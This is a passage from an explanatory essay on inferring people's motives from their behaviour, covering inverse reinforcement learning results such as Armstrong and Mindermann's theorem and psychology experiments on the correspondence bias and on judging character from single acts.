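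Economists use the same formula to infer preferences from choices, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In economists' usual interpretation, the person may choose the best option every time and seem erratic only because he knows things the observer does not. For example, the colleague who goes to the café only on Tuesdays may have a friend who works there that day.

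People's mistakes are often more structured than random carelessness. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, showed participants a figure that had to fetch one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one animation, the figure used a key too early and could no longer reach the red gem. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A model that allowed only for random slips shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach without a key. In a second task, figures spelled words with lettered blocks, and participants understood that a figure that had stacked "paer" was trying to spell "pear". A model that allowed for mistaken goals, plans and actions matched the participants' average guesses closely, with correlations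 of 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. The samples were small (18 and 27 people after exclusions), but this is good evidence that people can infer the goal behind a mistake.

These experiments also gave the participants a short list of possible goals, either three gems or five words. The applicant wondering about the landlord has to come up with the list. A motive missing from it cannot gain any probability, whatever the landlord does, and the probability it should have is divided among the motives that are listed. *AutoToM*, a computer program by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) that automates inverse planning, has a language model propose a few candidates for each state of mind and discard the improbable ones. Human observers presumably do something similar, so the applicant may never think of the nephew.

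Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that people often act from habit, so it would be a mistake always to interpret their actions as products of rational planning. For example, someone who sets off for the office on a Saturday out of habit, then turns round at the second traffic light, does not want to be at work.

A person's recurring errors mislead an observer more than occasional slips do. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, an observer who treats every mistake as random will go wrong when the same mistake recurs. Suppose a man arrives late at his mother's every Sunday because he always underestimates the traffic. An observer who treats each late arrival as a separate slip will think twenty in a row too unlikely to be chance, and will conclude that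 he does not want to see her. This is the independence problem again, because the twenty late arrivals have one cause.

### Why any motive fits any behaviour

Every method so far relies on some account of how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann, who work on artificial intelligence, asked what an observer could learn without one. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer infers what someone wants from their behaviour, but their argument applies to any observer.

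They give their observer far more evidence than anyone has. The observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, a complete pattern that they call the person's *policy* and write as π. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants, by giving a number to each action in each situation. Between the two is a *planner*, p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. So

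p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to know R, but p is also unknown, so the observer has to infer both R and p from π alone.

The first result is that any reward fits any behaviour. Any reward satisfies the equation when combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces this particular policy. On this account, our landlord might want a building full of foreigners and still turn them all away, because his conduct has no connection with his wishes. This is absurd, but nothing he could do would contradict it.

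Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by appealing to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. By this measure, contrived explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing at all and just behaves this way, and another is that he wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he is doing. The program for either needs only the person's policy and a few extra lines. Every correct explanation has to generate the policy anyway, so none can have a much shorter program.

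The razor also fails to exclude the opposite motive. Start from a sensible explanation, with planner p and reward R. Reverse the sign of every number in R, so that the person now wants whatever he was avoiding. Then replace p with a planner, −p, that reverses the sign of any reward before doing what p would have done with it. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A landlord who dislikes foreigners and acts on it behaves the same way as one who loves foreigners and reliably does the opposite of what he wants. A program describing the second landlord differs from one describing the first only by two changes of sign, so the programs are about equally long.

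Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation is much longer than the contrived ones. To describe a real person's biases, it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate and how much it changes what they will pay for wine. They present this step as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. Behaviour comes from a brain, and if brains contain anything like wants and ways of pursuing them, describing those might be the shortest way to specify the behaviour. The argument may also prove too much. "Everything happens exactly as it happens" fits all the observations in physics, but few people think this makes Occam's razor useless to physicists. Neither objection does much to rule out the opposite motive, though, because the program that assigns it is about as long as the sensible one, and the theorem doesn't establish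 which is shorter.

### What this means for everyday judgement

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more believable example than the mirror-image landlord. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, three kings and two tens, and can lose only if Bob is holding the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and takes his confidence as a sign that he does have them. Either way, calling is sensible. The two motives are opposites, but they lead to the same call because Alice believes something different about Bob's cards in each case.

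A friend could find out which motive Alice had by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work with a real Alice, but only because people already make many assumptions about those they watch. Asking her would also require assumptions. Her answer would be part of her policy, like everything else she would do, so it is evidence for one motive over the other only if the observer assumes something about her honesty and self-knowledge.

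People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. Most people would assume, for instance, that a woman who burns her hand on a pan did not want to. The theorem does not show that such assumptions are false, and Hume's point about the similarity of human minds gives some reason to trust them. But the assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently.

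The theorem matters less to the applicant than it may seem, because ordinary assumptions are enough to rule out a landlord who loves foreigners but perversely acts against that love. They do not help much in choosing between hostility and wanting the flat for his nephew, since both are familiar motives. But more ordinary evidence could settle that question. If the nephew finds another flat and the landlord also refuses the next foreign applicant, hostility becomes more likely.

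Observing someone's behaviour cannot help us choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that takes up the theorem, compares such explanations to general relativity and a theory on which tiny invisible angels push everything around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could tell these two theories apart. In Bayesian terms, every possible observation has a likelihood ratio of one, so the odds between the theories never change.

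### Predicting a person and knowing their motive

A physicist can ignore the angels because both theories make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a person's behaviour can ignore rival motives for the same reason. Hume's prisoner, for example, could predict the gaoler's refusal without knowing the reason for it.

It matters to anyone who wants to help or blame the person. A reader's comment on the same essay describes someone who drinks a lot of coffee, perhaps because they like it, or perhaps because they can't wake up without it and would rather drink less. A friend who expects them to order coffee will be right in either case, but buying them a coffee machine is a kindness only in the first. The comment adds that people who try heroin tend to want more of it, so an observer with strange enough assumptions could decide that everyone wants heroin and that avoiding it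 is a mistake. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating people as having beliefs and goals in order to predict them better, whereas someone who hopes to satisfy a person's preferences is trying to find out what those preferences are.

Knowing what people want can also help predict what they will do in new circumstances. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and because the tax has hardly changed, past data could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists used the cars Danish drivers bought and sold under the high tax to estimate the drivers' preferences. The economists then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. Their calculation depends on the assumption that drivers choose sensibly, because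 that assumption links drivers' purchases to their preferences.

Even an observer who knows what someone wants may be unable to predict what they will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for artificial agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical system always picks the treatment it expects to work best. The observer knows this goal and has seen how each treatment affects both the disease and the patients' blood pressure. Then some patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two accounts of how the system thinks the disease works. Both fit everything it has done so far, but they lead to different treatment choices for the patients taking the other drug. An observer can sometimes rule out one of the options, but not in this example.

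The proof assumes an agent that chooses optimally, and people don't, but the difficulty seems general. Suppose the applicant learned that the landlord cares only about getting his rent. The applicant still wouldn't know what the landlord would do if a bank offered to guarantee it. The landlord may think that foreign tenants pay late, in which case the guarantee should reassure him, or he may mistakenly believe that the law makes it harder to let to them.

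### What an observer cannot recover even with the right assumptions

Even if the observer knows how the person gets from wants to acts, several sets of wants may still lead to identical behaviour, so the behaviour narrows down the wants without identifying them exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this *partial identifiability* in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

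The probabilities in the café formula depend only on β multiplied by value, so doubling how much the colleague cares about everything and halving β leaves them unchanged. A man with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore go to the café as often as a man with mild preferences who chooses with care. Adding the same amount to the value of every option also changes nothing. Neither ambiguity affects which coffee he prefers, so both are harmless for many purposes. But an observer who wants to know how *intensely* someone dislikes a group has to know how readily that person acts on their feelings.

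Seeing a person in different surroundings can reduce some of the ambiguity about their motives, because a motive that explains their behaviour in one setting may not explain it in another. Skalse and Abate cite earlier proofs of this. The method works only if the observer's account of how people choose is roughly right. Skalse and Abate expect any such account to be wrong to some degree, and they ask whether a small error in it leads to a small or a large error about what the person wants. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of choice led to badly wrong conclusions about rewards, and a better model reduced the error.

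One remedy is to learn how someone makes decisions from tasks where their goal is obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work of this kind, including a study that estimated people's skill at a driving task by assuming that nobody wanted to hit the obstacles. People can do something similar with those they know. A woman who has often seen her brother lose his temper over board games can better judge how much his shouting at a waiter shows about his motives.

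People may also not yet know what they want, so an early choice may show little beyond curiosity. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who watches someone try different kinds of film before deciding that they like thrillers best. They prove that if the person's choices improve over time, the observer can identify the favourite about as quickly as the person does by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. But if that improvement is all the observer knows about how the person learns, no method can reliably recover how much the person values the alternatives.

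Social behaviour is also ambiguous because people care about what happens to others. If Ann always leaves the last biscuit for Ben, she may like biscuits and be fond of him, or she may not like biscuits. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each person's reward as their own enjoyment plus a weight, λ, multiplied by the average enjoyment of the others. A positive λ means kindness, zero means indifference, and a negative λ means that the person gains when others lose. They prove that watching one group generally leaves several explanations open, even if the observer knows everybody's λ. Watching the same people in sufficiently different combinations can remove nearly all of the ambiguity. If Ann also leaves the last biscuit when she is with Carl, who dislikes biscuits, she probably doesn't want it herself.

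The method assumes that people know one another's tastes and that Ann is equally kind to everyone. The second assumption may be reasonable for a generally kind or spiteful person, but it fails for someone who dislikes one group. The landlord may be generous to his nephew, his neighbours and all his tenants. An observer who estimated a single λ from this behaviour would predict that he would treat the foreign applicant well.

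## Experiments on inferring attitudes from acts done under pressure

An act shows little about a person if nearly everybody in the same position would have done it. For more than half a century, psychologists have tested whether observers allow for this. They usually show people something that another person did under instruction, then ask what that person really thinks.

### The rule observers were supposed to follow

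In 1965 the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis published a model of how observers infer a person's disposition from an act, and Harold Kelley offered a broader theory two years later. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, find the same rule in both, that an observer should not use a disposition to explain what the situation has already explained. They compare a person under pressure to a balloon rising on a windy day. The wind may be the only reason it rises, so its rise doesn't show that it contains helium. Kelley called this adjustment *discounting*, meaning that an observer should give one possible cause less weight when another plausible cause is present.

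How far observers should discount one possible cause depends on whether another cause was enough to produce the effect by itself. A light bulb that stays dark during a power cut is no evidence that the bulb is faulty. But a balloon that rises in a strong wind is still some evidence that it contains helium, because the wind might not be enough to lift an ordinary balloon. Kelley recognised that observers should discount fully in some cases and only partly in others, but many later researchers assumed that full discounting was correct in their experiments.

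### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, reported three experiments on the subject. In the best known, 51 students at Duke University (36 men and 15 women) each read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro, which the experimenters said another student had written. They told some readers that the writer had chosen the side, and others that a course instructor had assigned it. Each reader then answered ten questions about the writer's true attitude, giving a total score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Carleton College's summary for students, *Jones & Harris (1967)*, gives the average scores.

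| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Knowing about the assignment only halved the gap between the two scores, although Jones and Harris had expected the gap to close. If readers had thought that the assignment fully explained the essay, the two scores in the bottom row would have been about the same. Psychologists call this pattern the *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer a matching disposition from an act even when the person was under pressure to do it.

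The readers took the assignment into account. They rated the writer of an assigned pro-Castro essay at 44.1, barely above the neutral score of 40. Knowing that the essay was assigned changed their ratings by 15.5 points for the pro-Castro writer but only 5.5 for the anti-Castro writer. Few American students in 1967 are likely to have admired Castro, so readers learned little from an attack on him that they would not have guessed. Jones and Harris had predicted that choice would matter more when a writer took an unlikely position, and all three experiments supported this to varying degrees.

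The experimenters did not check the readers' answers against any writer's real attitude, so the study had no criterion in the sense used earlier. It showed that readers broke the rule of full discounting, but whether they were wrong to do so depends on whether the rule was right.

### Does the finding hold up?

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to reproduce 28 psychological findings with participants from 36 countries and territories. Only about half of the findings held up, and the median effect shrank from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15. The correspondence bias held up, with an effect much larger than the median. In that experiment, 7,197 participants read an essay for or against the death penalty and then learned that the writer had had no choice of side. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), they rated the attitude of the writer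 of the favourable essay at 10.98 and that of the writer of the opposing essay at 4.45, a difference of 1.82 standard deviations. They also expected the writers to express similar views if they could talk freely.

Klein and colleagues were repeating a 2002 study by Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama, not the Castro study. All the essays in that study were assigned, so the result shows that readers draw conclusions from assigned essays but not how much they discount such essays. In the 2002 study, American students saw a gap of 7.5 points between the two writers, and Japanese students a gap of only about 2.3.

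*Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes* (Nalipay, 2017) followed the original design more closely. In the Philippines, 145 students read essays about a new and bitterly disputed law on reproductive health and rated the writers' attitudes on the scale from 10 to 70. Writers on the two sides were rated 54.0 and 33.3 when they had chosen their side, and 52.8 and 31.5 when it had been assigned. Choice made no significant difference, although the students' answers showed that they had understood the instructions. The gap for assigned essays was almost the same as at Duke (21.3 points, against 21.2). Choice mattered less in the Philippines because the students there inferred much less from freely chosen essays.

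### Why observers might correct too little

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross argued that observers have a mistaken theory of behaviour, in which they underrate the influence of situations and overrate that of dispositions. He called this the *fundamental attribution error*. In his view, readers of the Castro essays had failed to realise how hard it is for a student to defy an instructor. Ross thought the same mistake explained why the results of social psychology so often surprise people. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, for example, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. People who hear about the set-up expect far more participants to refuse than did.

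Ross's term "fundamental attribution error" is often used as another name for the correspondence bias, but the bias is a pattern in what people conclude, and the error is one theory of why they conclude it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues developed another theory in the 1980s, in which an observer who sees an act first infers a matching trait, quickly and with little effort. Correcting that inference for the situation comes afterwards and takes work, so people often stop too soon. If so, distracted observers should correct less. The encyclopedia entry *Over-Attribution Bias* reports that the bias is indeed larger when people are distracted or have little motivation to think.

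Gilbert and Malone describe four ways an observer can go wrong, including insufficient correction. For example, someone might watch a hostage make anti-American remarks on television.

- The viewer may not know that a gunman is standing behind the camera.
- The viewer may know about the gunman but wrongly believe that most hostages would refuse to speak.
- Knowing about the gunman may make the remarks themselves sound more extreme than they were.
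- The viewer may get all of this right and still subtract too little for the threat.

The situation can distort how an observer sees an act as well as how they explain it. In a 1976 experiment by Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel, observers watched a woman fidgeting. Those who believed she was talking about sex judged her to be a more anxious person than did those who believed she was talking about politics. The first group probably saw the fidgeting as a sign of nerves, and the second as a sign of boredom.

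An observer also has to know how the situation looked to the person in it. Gilbert and Malone imagine a senator who gives a speech in favour of abortion rights to a feminist organisation. Any astute politician might do that, so the speech is weak evidence of her convictions. It would be strong evidence if she had mistakenly believed she was addressing a convention of Catholic priests.

Observers who underrate a situation can see too little character in an act as well as too much. People who expect most of Milgram's participants to refuse will overlook how unusual those who did refuse were. Observers can also overrate situations. In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, people who had supervised a worker closely gave the supervision too much of the credit for the worker's honesty.

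### What an assigned essay should show

Students can refuse an instructor's assignment, and some do. In a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, about 67 per cent of the university students he instructed to write in support of a controversial school policy did so. Those who complied were therefore a little more likely than the average student to agree with the policy.

In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick worked out what an observer should infer from an act done under pressure. If the situation is certain to produce the act, the act shows nothing about the person. If the situation only makes the act more likely, then by Bayes' rule the observer should still become somewhat more confident that the person has a matching disposition. Suppose students are told to write an essay supporting a policy that half of them agree with, and that everyone who agrees obeys, as do two-thirds of the others. The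 likelihood ratio of a supportive essay is 1.5, and the probability that its writer agrees with the policy rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

Morris and Larrick also repeated the Castro study and asked participants how likely different students would be to write the essay, such as an opponent of Castro who had been told to write it. On average, participants put the chance that a student would comply with the instruction at 85 per cent. Their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates.

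Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, extend this argument to attitudes and pressures that come in degrees. In their main example, a museum visitor may drop $5 into a donation jar, perhaps while an attendant watches. If *a* is the probability that the visitor donates, *s* the strength of the situation and *d* the strength of the visitor's generosity, then

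log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of donating. Positive values of *s* and *d* make a donation more likely, negative values make it less likely, and zero has no effect. If a visitor with *d* = 1 is alone, *s* is zero and the probability of a donation is 73 per cent. A watchful attendant with *s* = 1.5 raises it to 92 per cent.

The table applies the equation to this generous visitor and to a stingy one, whose *d* is −1, in four situations. Comparing the two shows what an observer should conclude.

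| Situation | s | Generous visitor donates | Stingy visitor donates | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The donation jar is missing | −3 | 12% | 2% | 6.6 |
| Nobody is watching | 0 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| An attendant is watching | 1.5 | 92% | 62% | 1.5 |
| An attendant pleads that the museum may close | 3 | 98% | 88% | 1.1 |

A donation is always some evidence of generosity, but it is weaker evidence the more pressure there is to give. Someone who looks for a way to donate when there is no donation jar is probably very generous.

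Walker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Castro essays. They assume that the instructor's assignment has a strength of 2, so a student with no view of Castro would obey it 88 per cent of the time, and that students' attitudes vary widely, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5. On these assumptions, about three-quarters of all students would comply. When we solve the equations and convert the answers to the scale from 10 to 70, an ideal observer rates the writers of freely chosen essays at about 60 and 20, and the writers of assigned essays at about 52 and 28. The gap for assigned essays is therefore about 25 points, compared with 21 for the Duke students, who by this standard discounted the assigned essays slightly too much.

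That comparison depends on the assumptions. If a neutral student would obey 98 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a strength of about 4, the gap should be only about 11 points, and the Duke students discounted far too little. Jones and Harris did not ask readers how many students they thought would comply. Walker and colleagues chose the values themselves and did not try to fit them to the data. They accept that their argument concerns the pattern of the results rather than the exact numbers.

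Other evidence also supports their account. In a 1971 experiment by Jones and colleagues, readers inferred writers' attitudes from strongly or weakly argued essays about legalising marijuana. They thought a weak essay in favour of legalisation came from a mild supporter if the writer had chosen the side, but from an opponent if the side had been assigned. This is good reasoning, since a neutral student who followed the instruction would probably have made a better case. People read a lukewarm letter of recommendation the same way. An observer who ignored the assignment could not have reached this conclusion.

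But someone who misjudges how strong a situation is can reason perfectly from that mistake and still reach the wrong answer. Sherman's study shows that people can make such mistakes. Gilbert and Malone report that nearly three-quarters of the students whom Sherman asked to predict their behaviour said they would refuse to write the essay. Walker and colleagues report that only about a third of those who received the instruction did refuse. Sherman's predictors greatly underrated the pressure, whereas Morris and Larrick's participants, who put compliance at 85 per cent, seem to have overrated it. Sherman's students were predicting their own behaviour, though, and people may expect more independence of themselves than of others.

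### When observers know everything about the situation

The Castro essays cannot settle the argument, because nobody knows how strong the instructor's pressure was or what the writers really thought. Later researchers designed experiments in which they knew both.

Han, Liu and Loewenstein (2022), in *Confusing Context with Character*, recruited 817 people online. Each participant first decided how to divide $2 with a stranger. Pairs of participants then played one of two randomly assigned games, in which each player chose whether to cooperate. Whatever the other player did, a player earned more by cooperating in the "harmony game" and by refusing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In the harmony game, 95 per cent of players cooperated, compared with 39 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

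In the main version of the experiment, each participant saw the payoffs of both games and one player's choice in each. They then decided which player's division of the $2 they would rather receive a share from, and how much they would pay to get their preference. The players had divided the money before the games began, so the games could not have affected how much they gave. Harmony players gave an average of 66.9 cents and prisoner's dilemma players 66.6, but participants valued the harmony player's gift 11.67 cents more highly.

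Bayes' rule can explain the ratings of the Castro essays, but not that premium. Preferring someone who cooperated in the harmony game to someone who refused in the prisoner's dilemma makes sense, since those who refused had given only 60 cents. But players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma had given 77 cents, so a sensible observer should prefer them to harmony players. Because the games were assigned at random, these preferences should have cancelled out on average, but they did not. The clearest mistake was that 52 per cent of participants chose the harmony player even when the prisoner's dilemma player had cooperated despite the temptation.

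Playing both games reduced the premium to 7.78 cents, but the reduction was not statistically significant. When participants also saw what both players had done in both games, the premium fell to 2.14 cents, which was not significantly different from zero. This may not mean that they had learned to correct for the game, since they could now compare the two players in the same game and no longer needed to.

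Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, made it even easier for participants to allow for the situation. Participants looked at six contestants who had guessed people's weights from photographs, and bet on the three they thought would do best in the next round. The experimenters had picked three contestants at random and counted their guesses as correct only if they came within 4 pounds of the true weight. For the other three, anything within 30 pounds counted. Participants knew this, and could see every guess beside the true weight. Even so, 81 per cent of the contestants they chose came from the leniently marked group. The mistake made little difference to their results, since the contestants they chose went on to get 3.56 answers out of ten right and the three most accurate would have got 3.67. The task was also a short online survey that paid 50 cents, and Swift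 and colleagues accept that people with more time and motivation might have done better.

Professionals made similar mistakes in their own work. Swift and colleagues asked 23 admissions officers at a selective American university to assess nine imaginary applicants to business school. The officers saw each applicant's average college grade, the average for everyone at that college, and the difference between the two. They were also told that the colleges were equally good and equally selective, so the fair method was to judge applicants by the difference. The officers accepted 72 per cent of applicants from lenient colleges and 12 per cent of those from strict ones. Below-average applicants from lenient colleges had a slightly better chance than above-average applicants from strict ones (30 per cent against 26). When asked afterwards, the officers said that a college's average mattered about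 as much as the applicant's own grade, which is the right principle.

The officers corrected for only about half of the leniency. A grade point that came from a college's lenient grading should have added nothing to an applicant's chances, but it added about half as much as a grade point earned by outperforming classmates. In another of the experiments, 129 executives rated the managers of imaginary airports, some of which had a history of more punctual flights. The executives corrected much more fully. A percentage point of punctuality inherited from the airport counted about a seventh as much as one the manager had added.

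The officers may not have believed that the colleges were equally good, because real colleges with high grades often have better students. The weight-guessing experiment avoids this problem, since chance determined which contestants received lenient marking. Swift and colleagues also examined real applications to four business schools, with 19,503 applicants in the largest analysis. Applicants from colleges with higher average grades seemed to have an advantage over others who had outperformed their classmates by the same amount. This evidence is less clear because the advantage was not statistically significant in every analysis, and the analyses could only partly control for college quality.

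One of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of data fabrication in other work. Don Moore stated in Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators report where their data came from, that she was not involved in collecting the data for any of the four studies.

*On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* (Sharek, Swift and Moore, 2013) reports that participants made the same mistake about inanimate objects as about people, even with perfect information about both the situation and the behaviour. They kept making it when avoiding it was "a simple subtraction problem", and after a wide range of attempts to train or prompt them out of it.

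### What survives as an error

Readers can reasonably infer something about a writer's attitude from an assigned essay. A reader who thinks that a few students would have refused the assignment should conclude that a writer who obeyed is slightly more likely to agree with the essay. The same applies to Ross's other famous demonstration, a quiz in which people were randomly assigned to write the questions or answer them. Question-writers could draw on whatever obscure facts they knew, and observers judged them to be more knowledgeable than the contestants. Swift and colleagues point out that an observer who watches one contestant fail a series of easy questions has some reason to think that this contestant knows less. To correct for the roles, the observer would need to know how many questions contestants usually get right, and Ross's observers had no way to find out.

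The error that survives is that observers subtract only part of the situation's effect, even when they know its size. They did this in experiments where situations were assigned at random, the true answer was on record and observers stood to gain from being right. The share they failed to subtract ranged from about a seventh for the executives to about a half for the admissions officers.

A 1982 experiment by George Quattrone fits badly with Ross's explanation. If people had a general tendency to overrate dispositions, they should do so when they know a person's disposition and have to infer the situation. Quattrone told readers that the writer of an essay about marijuana already held the view it expressed, then asked them to estimate how much pressure the experimenters had put on the writer. The readers still inferred some pressure in the direction of the essay. Walker and colleagues argue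 that this is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to infer some agreement from an assigned essay, because neither opinions nor instructors fully determine what people write. But people who habitually underrated situations would not be expected to infer that pressure. *Over-Attribution Bias* concludes that people first attribute an act to whichever cause they happen to be thinking about, and then adjust for the other.

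Gilbert's theory of effortful correction fits these experiments better, since people who stopped correcting too soon would leave some of the bias in place, as the experiments found. Han and colleagues, whose participants could see the payoffs of both games throughout, doubt that it is a full explanation. They think that the participants failed to grasp how far people's choices depend on the game, and that seeing the same person act differently in two games made this obvious. Their results cannot fully rule out that participants simply misjudged how tempting the prisoner's dilemma is, which would also lead them to wrongly think a player selfish.

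Most of these experiments concern attitudes and abilities rather than motives. Readers of an assigned essay already know that one motive for writing it was to do what the instructor asked. John Sabini and his colleagues argued in 2001 that this makes the contrast between person and situation misleading, because a wish to please an instructor belongs to the writer as much as an opinion of Castro does. The assignment affects the writer through something the writer wants, so an observer who attributes an act to "the situation" has usually identified a very common motive.

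Suppose a letting agent turns down a foreign applicant because the building's owner has told her to accept only locals, and she wants to keep the owner's business. The applicant may suspect that she also dislikes foreigners. Her compliance is weak evidence of this, because some agents would have refused the instruction, but the experiments suggest that the applicant will be too confident of it. Finding out how she treats foreign applicants when she works for other owners would help more than thinking harder about this one rejection.

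## Experiments on judging character from one wrong or kind act

Observers also judge acts that seem to have been done without outside pressure, and they find some much more revealing than others. The investment bank Merrill Lynch paid its chief executive, John Thain, $83.1 million a year. This caused much less anger than the news, in early 2009, that he had spent $28,000 of the company's money on office curtains while cutting thousands of jobs. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, argue that buying the curtains did little damage but seemed to show what sort of man Thain was.

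In one experiment, 81 people chose between two candidates for chief executive, one of whom wanted $1 million more in salary. Participants leaned towards the cheaper candidate if he also asked for a cash bonus, but towards the more expensive one if the cheaper candidate asked for a $40,000 marble table instead. They thought the man who wanted the table had less integrity, and less still if he wanted it personalised.

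In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier propose a general explanation for such reactions, in which people who judge a wrong are often asking whether the person is good or bad rather than whether the act was right. As Hume held, the act matters as a sign of character, so an observer may learn more from a small wrong than from a large one.

### The girlfriend and the cat

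If people judge an act separately from the character of the person who did it, there should be cases in which the lesser wrong suggests the worse character. Tannenbaum and colleagues gave 68 students a story about two men, John and Robert, who each learn that their girlfriend has been unfaithful. In a rage, one beats up his girlfriend and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Students compared the men on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers counted against the man who beat the cat. The average rating was 3.04 for the acts and 4.47 for the men's characters, so students thought that beating the girlfriend was the worse act but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. About three-quarters of the students showed this split individually.

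In a second experiment, 273 adults each read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100, with higher numbers being worse. They rated beating the cat at 73 and beating the girlfriend at 80. The man who beat the cat scored 61 for character, and the man who beat his girlfriend scored 51.

In this second experiment, participants judged the man's character on how sadistic and cruel he was, and how likely he was to have normal human feelings. Someone could think that the man who beat his girlfriend was less sadistic but still consider him more unjust or more dangerous. The result therefore doesn't show that people thought he was the better man.

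One possible explanation is that fewer men beat cats. The students did think it was rarer, but those who thought it especially rare did not judge the man more harshly. This makes sense in Bayesian terms, because even a rare act, such as collecting antique doorknobs, is evidence of cruelty only if cruel people do it more often than others.

A better explanation may be the number of motives that could explain each act. Jealousy and humiliation might explain why a man hits an unfaithful girlfriend, without excusing it, but the cat had done nothing to him. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier note that observers learn less from an act when several motives could plausibly explain it. Observers learn more from acts that are extreme, that require a sacrifice, or that the person chose quickly and easily. In one study the three researchers describe, people read about a killer who seemed to have enjoyed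 the killing, for instance because he cut up the body. They judged him more harshly but did not think the killing itself was any more wrong.

### A punch and a muttered slur

Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier, in *When Actions Speak Volumes*, asked 82 American adults to compare two factory managers who were unhappy with a coworker. One punched him in the face. The other muttered a racial slur about him that nobody heard. Some participants compared the acts and others compared the men's characters, on a scale from 1 to 7 where numbers above 4 meant that the punch, or the manager who threw it, was worse. The acts scored 5.64 and the characters 3.42. Participants clearly thought the punch was the worse act. They thought the manager who muttered the slur had the worse character, but by a small margin, and only 43 people answered that question.

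It seems reasonable to infer more about someone's motives from a slur that nobody hears than from one said at a dinner with colleagues. The dinner guest may have been trying to fit in, but the manager had nobody to impress. The manager might still have been angry and used the most offensive word he knew. Participants rated his moral character in general, so the experiment does not show how many of them thought he had an antipathy to black people.

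In 2013 the television cook Paula Deen said in a court deposition that she had used a racial slur about 25 years earlier, in a private conversation with her husband. Most of her major sponsors dropped her, and the interviewer Matt Lauer told her that the public was weighing whether she was a racist. A question that covers decades of private conversation gives many chances to find one offensive remark. How much her answer shows about her character depends partly on how many other Americans of her age could truthfully have said that they had never used the word.

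Uhlmann and colleagues also found that the order of the questions affects the answers. They asked 249 people to compare stealing a car with defacing a picture of Martin Luther King in private, and to say which act was more immoral and which showed worse character. When people judged the acts first, 59 per cent said that defacing the picture showed worse character, and significantly fewer said that it was the worse act. When they judged character first, more of them also called it the worse act, and the difference disappeared. Someone who judges character first and then treats the seriousness of the act as new evidence about the person is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

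People's judgment of a motive can change how they remember the facts. In a 2006 study by Pizarro and colleagues, some people read that a customer had deliberately left a restaurant without paying, and others read that he had forgotten to pay. The first group remembered the bill as larger.

### Why one bad act may count for more than one good act

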